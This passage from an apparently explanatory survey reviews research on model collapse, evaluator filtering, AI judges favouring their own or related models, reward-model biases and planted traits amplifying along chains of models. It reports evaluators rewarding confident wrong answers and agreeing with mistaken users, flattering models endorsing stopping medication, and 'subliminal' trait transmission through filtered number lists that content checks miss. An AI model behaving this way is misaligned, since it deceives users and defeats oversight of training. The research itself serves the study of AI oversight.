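Records of human behaviour can become biased in a similar way. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) studied recommendation systems mathematically. When users follow an AI system's suggestions and the platform retrains the system on the resulting clicks, its recommendations can concentrate on fewer items, with less popular items disappearing first. Although the clicks come from people, they partly repeat what the model recommended.

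A model trained only on model-written data can remain stable if the model that wrote the data had stable sources of data itself. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that whether a model collapses depends on whether it learns, directly or through others, from a model without a stable source of data.

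### Checking what models write

Filtering is a second defence, because a checker can often recognise a good answer that a model cannot reliably pick out from its own attempts. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that summarise what a matrix does. When the model produced 50 candidate answers for each problem, at least one was within 1% of the truth for 60% of problems. The candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19% of problems.

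They then worked out how good a checker has to be. Their mathematical model has two possible labels for each example and an unlimited supply of machine-labelled examples, some of them wrong. Let φ be the chance that the checker keeps a correctly labelled example and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Training succeeds as long as the share of wrong labels stays below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The threshold is the share of wrong labels, before checking, at which right and wrong labels are equally common among the examples kept. Without a checker, it is 50%. A checker that keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%. The new model becomes perfectly accurate below the threshold and learns the exact opposite of the truth above it. The change is this abrupt only because the data are unlimited.

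In the eigenvalue task, a model trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the original training set, did worse than the model that wrote them. A perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. The researchers also tried checkers that let some wrong answers through at random. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook its predecessor once the checker rejected about half the wrong answers.

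That is encouraging for imperfect evaluators, but these checkers made their mistakes at random. An evaluator with a blind spot might accept right and wrong answers to one kind of question equally often. ψ then equals φ for those questions, so filtering gives no protection on them, however well the evaluator performs elsewhere.

A more capable model isn't necessarily better at selecting training data. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise news, used it to summarise a much larger set of articles, and retrained the model on a selection of those summaries. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but chose training examples about as well as random selection. Llama-2 did better when it selected from its own output, apparently because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. The extra articles also gave the retrained model information the original hadn't seen. The best selection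 method compared each summary with one written by a professional.

### Where an imperfect evaluator leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, followed filtering over many rounds and calculated where it ends. They used linear regression, in which the true relationship is

y = x·θ* + noise

Here x is a list of inputs, such as a house's size and age, y is the outcome, such as its price, and θ* is the list of true weights that connects them. A first model estimates the weights from a small amount of real data. It then generates examples of its own, and an evaluator accepts an example if

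|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

The evaluator's estimate of the weights is θc, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". The radius r sets how far the weights may lie from that centre, so a smaller r makes the evaluator stricter. The size of the inputs is ‖x‖, and σc allows for noise. The evaluator's bias is the distance between θc and θ*.

The next model learns only from the accepted examples, and the process repeats. Nobody adds real data after the first round, and each round discards the previous examples, so the evaluator is the only source of correction. It only accepts or rejects each example, and the model never receives θc.

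A one-number example shows how a model's own answers, filtered by an evaluator, can still shift the next model. Suppose the evaluator accepts numbers between 8.5 and 12.5, and the model generates numbers scattered around 8. The evaluator rejects more of the low numbers than the high ones, so the accepted numbers average more than 8. The next model, trained on the accepted numbers, centres on that higher average. The average keeps rising with each new model until it reaches 10.5, the middle of the accepted range, where the evaluator rejects as many high numbers as low ones.

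Yi and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with many weights. After k rounds,

expected squared distance from θc ≤ ρ^(2k) × (expected squared distance at the start) + sampling noise

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks towards zero. The sampling noise also disappears if the number of accepted examples per round keeps growing without limit. The model therefore ends at the evaluator's centre, wherever the truth lies. A stricter evaluator gets it there sooner but does not change the destination.

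If the distance is multiplied by exactly ρ each round, the earlier equation applies, with the share passed on, a, equal to ρ and the error added each round, c, equal to (1 − ρ) times the evaluator's bias. The ceiling c/(1 − a) then equals that bias, so the successor eventually inherits all of the evaluator's error but no more.

### Why early gains can mislead

Suppose the truth is 10, the evaluator's range is centred on 10.5 and the first model's estimate is 8. In the table, a strict evaluator closes about 55% of the remaining gap between the estimate and 10.5 each round, and a lenient one about 33%. The table omits sampling noise.

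| Round | Estimate, strict | Error, strict | Estimate, lenient | Error, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 |

The error falls from 2 to 0 as the estimate reaches the truth, then rises to 0.5 as the estimate moves on to the evaluator's centre at 10.5. A developer who checked only the first few rounds would see excellent progress, and one who relied on the evaluator would see progress throughout, because every round brings the estimate closer to 10.5, even when it moves away from the truth.

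Yi and colleagues distinguish three long-run outcomes. With an unbiased evaluator, the model keeps improving and converges to the truth. With a mildly biased one, the model improves at first, because filtering removes chance errors left over from the small real dataset, but then levels off or gets worse. With a strongly biased one, the model ends up worse than it began. In the example, that would happen if the evaluator's centre were above 12 or below 8. Yi and colleagues consider mild bias the most realistic case, since no evaluator is perfect.

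The bound also depends on the evaluator rejecting estimates that are too low as well as those that are too high. They proved that if it rejects only those that are too high, the estimates drift downwards without limit, though in ever smaller steps. An AI evaluator that penalised short answers but never long ones might lengthen its successors' answers in the same way.

### Tests on digits and news summaries

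Yi and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. A separate evaluator model, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, scored its output. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers retrained the generator on the best-scoring 10% of images for each digit. They measured quality by a standard distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The best retrained generator reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images deteriorated badly. Evaluators trained on fewer real images improved quality less, and with some of them quality eventually fell.

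A second measure, of how well the generator accounts for real digits, gave a different result. Lower is again better. In a longer run of 50 rounds, this score improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds and later worsened, ending at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images. Meanwhile, the digits kept looking sharper. The evaluator rewarded realistic appearance, so the generator improved at that but got worse at accounting for real digits, which the evaluator did not check. This is close to the pattern in the worked example.

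When the researchers started with a generator already trained on all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved the images, because the evaluator could add only information that the generator lacked.

In the news test, a language model with 135 million parameters summarised articles for 15 rounds. The researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model improved and then levelled off, while an unfiltered version fluctuated around its starting score. Because the filter relied on human-written summaries, the test shows the benefit of a good outside check but provides little evidence about what a biased AI evaluator would pass on.

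### When the evaluator changes too

The theorem assumes that one evaluator judges every round. In a real lineage, a model that the evaluator helped train may replace it. If that model has settled at 10.5 and judges by the same standard, the next lineage of estimates will also settle at 10.5, and the error will not grow. If every handover shifts the standard by another 0.5 in the same direction, the error will be 1 after the first handover and 1.5 after the second. The theorem does not cover handovers, so it cannot be used to predict which will happen.

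In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) studied a loop in which the evaluator does change. They repeatedly fine-tuned programming models on 5,000 samples selected from the models' own code. In some runs, they selected the samples with fixed checks, such as whether the code compiled. In others, the current model selected the samples, either by the probability it assigned to each program or by a yes-or-no judgement of quality.

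Selection by the model sometimes seemed to work well in early rounds but later stopped working. In the clearest case, the model's yes-or-no judgements became more favourable while the programs solved fewer test problems. Song and colleagues also proved that once a model is equally likely to accept anything it writes, training continues as if there were no evaluator.

The fixed checks could not weaken in this way, and they kept the code executable, but a program that compiles can still solve the wrong problem. Every model in the experiment, including those trained with the fixed checks, ended below its starting score.

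## Do AI evaluators favour models like themselves?

A bias compounds across a lineage only if models that pick up a quirk also reward it more strongly as evaluators. If evaluators favour certain kinds of text regardless of how they themselves write, the bias accumulates without compounding.

An evaluator shows self-preference when it scores its own or related models' output above equally good output from others. Experiments on self-preference have produced conflicting results, partly because it is hard to establish that two texts are equally good, and partly because some experiments compare a model's writing with a person's while others compare it with another model's.

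### A preference for machine-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, borrowed a method economists use to detect discrimination, in which employers receive identical job applications under different names. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, using a list of each product's features. Eight language models then saw the human and machine descriptions side by side, in both orders, and had to recommend one. Seven of the eight chose GPT-4's version 79 to 96% of the time. The eighth, a very small model, chose almost at random. GPT-3.5's descriptions had a smaller advantage.

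Both descriptions in a pair were of the same product, so the choice should have been close to even unless one description was more informative or persuasive. To check this, Laurito and colleagues asked research assistants to choose without knowing who had written what. The research assistants picked GPT-4's product descriptions only 28% of the time. However, they picked its summaries of scientific papers 60% of the time, and most of the models picked those summaries 70 to 82% of the time. GPT-4 may simply write good abstracts, so the researchers identified a bias only for products.

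*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found a similar preference using 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI became common. Several models rewrote the résumés and then compared their own versions with the human ones. After controls for quality, the measured bias towards a model's own version was 67 to 82% for the major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

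When the rival résumé came from another model, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own version by 69% over Meta's Llama 3.3's, but by only 28% over GPT-4o's. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own. Xu and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce the bias against human writing. They told the evaluator to ignore where a résumé came from, and they let smaller models vote alongside it. These remedies reduced the bias by 17 to 63%.

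### Own text or any model's text?

A model that chooses its own text over a person's may prefer its own writing or machine-written text in general. To tell which, researchers need several models to judge one another's writing as well as their own. In the invented example below, each figure is how often an evaluator chooses a model's text over a person's.

| | Text by model A | Text by model B |
|---|---|---|
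| Evaluator A | 80% | 70% |
| Evaluator B | 75% | 65% |

Both evaluators choose their own text over the human text. Both also choose A's text more often than B's, and A chooses machine-written text slightly more often than B does, whichever model wrote it. On average, the evaluators choose their own text 72.5% of the time and the other model's text equally often, so neither shows an extra preference for its own writing.

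*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) applied this test to the final version of the experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025). There, five models both wrote and judged descriptions of products, papers and films, making 21,828 valid choices. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The bonus for a model's own text was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films, or 1.9 overall.

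Żatuchin tested whether chance could explain the overall figure by trying all 120 ways of matching the five evaluators to the five writers. Seventeen gave a bonus at least as large as the real one. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a bonus of 5 points, but could easily have missed one below about 3. Even a bonus of 5 points would be small compared with the gap of 41 to 59 points between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions.

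The order of the texts also affected many choices. Llama 3.1 chose by position for 72% of its own product descriptions and 26% of other models', which made it seem to dislike its own writing. When Żatuchin removed those choices, this apparent dislike almost disappeared.

This reanalysis provides little evidence about favouritism within a model family, because its five models are old and only two came from the same company. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which gives him a commercial interest in whether models have the same preferences. However, the underlying data are public, and every recalculated figure matched the published one.

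*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when newer models judge cover letters. Eleven models each wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, they broadly agreed on which models wrote best. Their average rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Letters by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, and those by a small Llama model scored 0.53 below. When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the correlation fell to 0.27 and the largest advantage over the average fell to 0.12 points.

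Pagan and colleagues also found self-preference. When evaluators could see the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above average on a ten-point scale, while the nine evaluators together scored them 0.10 above. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 0.19 and 0.12. Both models therefore favoured their own letters by roughly a tenth of a point. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no self-preference.

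The researchers traced both kinds of preference to measurable features of the letters. All nine evaluators gave higher scores to letters that were closer in meaning to the job advertisement, and more readable letters also scored higher. GPT-4o-mini's letters matched the advertisement most closely, but as an evaluator it gave this feature the least weight. When evaluators saw only the letters, the panel's favourite writer overall was also the model most critical of its own writing.

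Across these models, writing habits did not reliably predict what a model favoured in others' writing. This is evidence against compounding. But this comparison is of different models at one time, and the link might be closer between a model and its direct successor.

### Evaluators and the models they helped to train

A successor can pick up an evaluator's style from its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the higher scores that an evaluator gives to a model trained on text from that evaluator or a related model.

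They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned separate copies of a small model on each set of answers, which gave each large model a "student". The students answered questions from two standard tests, and the large models judged which student's answer was better. For each student, the researchers calculated

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

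and then averaged the results for the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. Both judges see the same answers, so the score doesn't depend on which student is really better.

The main score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, with students built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. This is equivalent to a student winning about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is. Li and colleagues then changed the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

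| Who wrote the student's training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using new prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4-turbo | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

The second and third rows describe a short lineage, in which one model was trained on the judge's answers and the next on that model's answers. The judge favoured this second model, its "grandchild", 82 to 94% as strongly as it favoured its direct student.

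The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers only ranked pairs of answers for preference training. An evaluator that grades a successor's answers may therefore pass on much less of its style than one that writes answers for the successor to copy. In mixed training data, the score rose with the share that came from the teacher, and the researchers found no safe threshold.

Judges favoured their students without recognising them. When asked to identify their own students' answers, they were right 30 to 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. A small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was 82% accurate, so the answers did contain clues to which student wrote them. In a separate test with a different judge, a neutral model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping the content, which cut the favouritism score for the GPT and Gemini students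 from 17.5% to 9.0%. Favouritism was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger in writing and programming.

One pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, showed almost no leakage, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for two kinds of student. Perhaps neither model strongly preferred its own style. But the score would also be close to zero if both had the same preferences, because it only counts disagreements between judges.

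DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*) looked for such favouritism while building an AI coach for dental hygiene students, and found none. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 scenarios with feedback, and the researchers fine-tuned two small models, from the Granite and Qwen families, on up to 3,800 of them. Five judges then scored the models' feedback on 200 other scenarios for seven qualities, including correctness and safety.

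If Claude favoured models trained on Claude's writing, Claude Sonnet 5.5 should have graded the students more generously relative to GPT-6.1 Sol as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to 3,800. Across seven qualities and two students, the gap between the two judges moved clearly in the predicted direction in three of 14 cases and clearly in the opposite direction in six. No quality showed the predicted change for both students. Judges from the Granite and Qwen families did not detectably favour the student from their own family either.

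This is evidence against a large effect in that task, but the design could have missed one. Even the smallest training set came entirely from Claude, so favouritism that had reached its full size by 1,000 examples would not have grown with more. DeShong and colleagues also had judges score one answer at a time, and many answers received full marks, which left little room for favouritism to raise scores. Li and colleagues made their judges choose between two answers to open-ended questions, where a slight preference can decide the outcome. No dental expert graded the feedback, so nobody knows which judge was most accurate.

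### Evaluators that share a model's mistakes

Evaluators can also favour models that think alike, whatever their style. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this likeness called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

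CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every question has four options. If they are independent, they will both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. When both are wrong, they will pick the same wrong option a third of the time, or on 1.3% of all questions. Expected agreement is therefore 64% + 1.3% = 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would.

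Under CAPA, two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing. An older measure of shared errors ignored this difference. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly favour different answers still count as fairly similar.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explains part of this, because a capable judge resembles other capable models, which answer more questions correctly. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for every judge. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small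 Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%).

Even a judge that isn't biased towards similar models will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, because without an answer key it has to rely on its own judgement of what is correct. This is a blind spot in the strict sense, and it can also lead the judge to accept the same wrong answers from other companies' models.

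The researchers then compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Goel and colleagues don't know why, and they point out that their results are correlations, because nobody has made a model less similar to its judge while keeping its ability the same.

Similarity also limited how much one model could learn from another. In 12 pairings, a larger model was trained on a smaller one's answers to 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, with bigger gains on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes before training. An evaluator very similar to the model it trains may therefore overlook more of that model's errors and improve it less.

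### Telling favouritism from good judgement

A strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is right. Researchers can check this on tasks that have a correct answer. Żatuchin describes work by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), who found that most of the self-preference that strong judges showed on such tasks was justified.

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers need another way to hold quality constant. When Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 judges pairs of equally good answers, eight judges favoured their own answers and nine marked their own down. In another experiment in Żatuchin's survey, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Roytburg and colleagues (2026) compared self-preference with the ordinary variation in each judge's votes, and only about half of the previously reported cases exceeded it.

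The evidence that evaluators favour models from their own family has held up rather better. Żatuchin cites two experiments from 2026 that measured this favouritism separately from a model's preference for its own text. Awuni and colleagues found that models from the evaluator's family received 3.4 to 8.4 points more than they otherwise would have. Philipp and colleagues used doctors' judgements of clinical answers as a reference and found an advantage of 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 points within the Gemma family.

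Human judgement is a useful reference, but it is not neutral. Laurito and colleagues relied on a small number of research assistants, and they accept that models might in principle be better shoppers than people. Comparing AI evaluators with one another controls for quality, since they all judge the same text, but it cannot detect a preference they all share.

### Why a shared taste matters more for successors

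A bias found in only one model family will have less influence when other families help select the training data. Suppose evaluators from three families take turns selecting over six rounds, so each family selects twice. Whenever an evaluator that favours a certain style selects, it multiplies the style's odds by 1.5. If the style starts at 10% and only one family favours it while the others are neutral, it reaches 20%. If all three favour it, it reaches 56%.

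Mixing model families, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Ultra, should therefore weaken a bias peculiar to Qwen or DeepSeek, but it would not reduce a preference for polished AI-written prose that Qwen, DeepSeek and NVIDIA's own models all share.

A preference shared across model families is also harder to notice, because an auditor from another family will have it too. If every model recommends product descriptions that most buyers would pass over, only people, or a test that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, could show this.

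Evaluators' preference for machine-written text is large and well replicated, but it is better evidence for steady accumulation than for a runaway loop. Their much smaller preference for text from their own model, or its family, is the one that could push a above 1.

### Where the tastes come from

Developers usually make a reward model by further training an ordinary language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined how much the reward model retains from the original. They compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every word in its vocabulary.

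Psychologists have lists of words they associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked the agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked the communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing ever.

The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the distributions are bell-shaped, a random value from the higher distribution would exceed a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time. This moderate difference was visible among the top answers. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

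These ten reward models differed in their training as well as their origins. But in earlier work by some of the same researchers, two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data gave their top scores to different words. The top words were variations of "Love" for the Gemma-based model and "Freedom" for the Llama-based one. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the underlying language models, even before they were trained as assistants. It appeared in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tested, and it generally increased with model size.

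They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human and synthetic preferences, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In a second series, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap further, and it took roughly 100,000 to overcome most of it. A similar gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma remained after 100,000. Another research group's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the group's training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities.

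Preference data from outside the lineage can weaken an inherited taste, but a small amount may leave much of it in place. A developer who builds each reward model on the previous language model could pass on a taste without using the older language model to write or label any training data.

The training that follows adds tastes of its own. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including some of the best available, and found persistent biases in all of them:

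- **Length.** An older model preferred long answers. Newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.
- **Confidence.** All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average.
- **Agreement with the user.** When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, it sided with the user 24 to 63% of the time.
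- **Position.** The place of the correct answer in a list changed how often the reward models chose it, by 2 to 28%.

Different developers trained two of the reward models from the same version of Llama. One sided with mistaken users 31% of the time and the other 58%, so the starting model does not fully determine how a reward model behaves. The length bias also reversed, which shows that a quirk does not always keep growing in one direction while developers are trying to correct it.

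Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. For length, they measured the average difference between a reward model's internal activity on long and short correct answers, then removed that component from its later calculations. The method worked for length, confidence and position, and average accuracy on a general test fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. It failed for agreement with the user, because removing the bias also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right.

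The method was also unsuited to a bias that bears more directly on self-preference. Fein and colleagues used ten language models and 4,800 answers to measure how predictable each answer was to one model compared with the others. All five reward models' scores depended slightly on this relative predictability, so the reward models were rewarding or penalising the styles of particular language models. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, which would account for roughly 1% of the variation in how answers ranked. For individual language models, it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative.

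Predictability could explain how a bias compounds from one model to the next. According to Żatuchin's survey, Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Training a successor on more text in a particular style makes that style more predictable to it, so it might reward the style more than its predecessor did. The correlations Fein and colleagues measured suggest this effect would usually be weak. Some were negative, which would make a reward model penalise a familiar style.

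## Do traits grow, hold or fade along a chain of models?

Several research groups built chains of models in 2026 to test whether traits strengthen from one model to the next. They usually planted a trait in the first model and measured it in each successor. Most planted traits held steady or faded. Traits grew reliably mainly when researchers trained on preferences and started each round from the previous round's model.

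### Seven planted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested the widest range of traits. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) They planted seven, one at a time, in models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families: a mystical tone, superstitious optimism, flattery, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, a habit of giving reckless advice, and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. The first model learned its trait from a small set of examples and then wrote the training text for the next model, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions for the trait and for coherence, both on a scale from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the first model.

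In supervised fine-tuning, each successor imitated its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. The successor normally began as a fresh copy of the original model, so those answers were the only link between generations. With 250 or 1,000 examples per round, the mystical tone stayed at about the same strength. In longer chains, it lasted for 20 rounds without growing.

Smaller samples gave erratic results. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples and each successor trained on 30 or 40, but it almost vanished by the sixth round when the first model had learned it from 26. Roe and colleagues then repeated the runs in which a trait had grown, using new random choices. When they kept the same first model, the trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they retrained the first model as well, it grew in only one of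 170, partly because the retrained model often failed to pick up the trait.

The second method used free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate on a small scale how models are pretrained on web text that earlier models wrote. Traits grew in 12 of 270 runs: five for the mystical tone, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for reckless advice. In the largest model, traits grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. Several of these cases recurred when the researchers changed the training settings, so they were not all flukes.

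Preference training gave a different result. Each round trained the model to prefer the latest model's answers over the original model's. When every round continued from the latest model's parameters, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew repeatedly, in some runs to an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately and reckless advice hardly at all. When every round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. It returned only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even then it stopped after the second round.

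### Why continued preference training compounds

When a successor is trained to imitate its predecessor, a perfect copy would have the trait just as strongly, and an imperfect copy usually has it more weakly. Preference training instead rewards the successor for resembling the latest model more and the original model less. The further apart those two models are, the more strongly training moves the successor in that direction.

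Whether a trait grows or fades can depend on which model each round of training starts from. As a simplified example, let g be the gap in the trait between the latest model and the original, and suppose that a round of preference training adds half of g to whichever model it starts from. The next model's gap from the original is then 1.5g if training starts from the latest model and 0.5g if it starts from the original.

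| Round | Gap, continuing from the latest model | Gap, restarting from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 0.06 |

In the earlier equation, a is 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. If a round added more than the whole gap, a would exceed 1 even after a restart, which may be why the most aggressive settings produced some growth.

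Continuing from the latest model is not enough to amplify a trait reliably. When Roe and colleagues tried it with imitation, hopelessness grew in some runs and collapsed in others, much as it had with restarts. Continued training on documents produced no significant growth. Reliable amplification needed both a training signal that rewards the difference and parameters that carry the gains forward.

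In this experiment, the latest model's answer won every time, without an evaluator making any choices. The researchers had in mind users who come to prefer whatever the newest model does. An AI evaluator with a slight preference for its own style would pick the latest model's answer only somewhat more often than chance, so its effect would be much weaker. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another.

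An earlier experiment, which Roe's team cites, did find that a trait grew through imitation. Ze Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, on political articles it had generated, and its political bias increased.

### The cost in coherence

Traits that grew usually damaged the model's writing. In one run, the superstitious model reached the maximum score for its trait while answering almost entirely in emojis. Hopeless models repeated apologies, and a mystical one wrote strings of very short sentences. Roe and colleagues think this makes amplification partly self-defeating, since a developer would notice the damage.

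But this safeguard is weaker after preference training. Coherence scores often stayed high while the trait grew, although sentences became shorter. The researchers also estimated how many plausible continuations each model had at each word. That number rose with the trait, so the models were not just repeating one phrase. It fell only in the runs where coherence collapsed.

Flattery is a second exception. In the imitation runs where it grew, the models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. A developer who checked only writing quality could miss the increase in flattery.

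### A preference hidden in numbers

A trait can also pass through text unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed every answer that contained anything except numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists named cats as its favourite animal more often.

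The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. When the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher, training it to reproduce those numbers can also shift its other behaviour toward the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved that, when the two models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step that imitates the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher. An evaluator that checks the training text for unwanted content would find nothing to remove.

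Their experiments covered one generation. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the chain to ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 90 examples until it always chose the owl when asked about animals. The model then answered 30,000 requests to continue a number sequence, and a filter kept only answers made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and that copy produced the numbers used to train the next one.

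Across three such chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the first model to 55.6% in its immediate successor and 21.1% in the tenth generation. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Much of the loss came in the first step, when the training material changed from text about owls to numbers. The decline then slowed, with each generation keeping about 86% of its predecessor's share between the first and fifth generations and about 93% between the fifth and tenth. If that 93% held, the share would halve roughly every ten generations. Ten generations are too few to show whether it would eventually reach zero.

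Vo and colleagues also measured how learning to prefer owls had changed the first models' internal activity, then checked how far each successor's activity had shifted in the same direction. By the tenth generation, the shift was still 57.5% of its original size, although owls appeared in only 21.1% of answers.

The tenth-generation models had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation. When the researchers removed it, none of the three models mentioned an owl in 60 answers, but the internal shift remained on every question. The researchers then added the successors' internal shift to the original model, again without a system prompt, and it mentioned owls in 19% of its answers. A behavioural test in the wrong setting could therefore miss a trait that is present but inactive. However, to build their main internal test, the researchers needed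 models that they knew had the trait, which a developer searching for an unknown blind spot would not have.

The decay figures describe only these three chains and can't be taken as typical. The researchers fixed one chain's random seed in advance, but chose the other two because most of their first models' output passed the filter. Eight first models all mentioned owls every time, yet the share of their output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The filter removed nearly all the output of two of them because they rarely answered with numbers alone, and a chain that began from such a model did not pass on the preference.

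### Does the effect depend on the training method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from a particular shortcut in fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and learns a compact correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

W₀ is the table of original parameters. B and A are two much smaller tables whose product is the correction, and α scales that correction. The rank r limits how complicated the correction can be.

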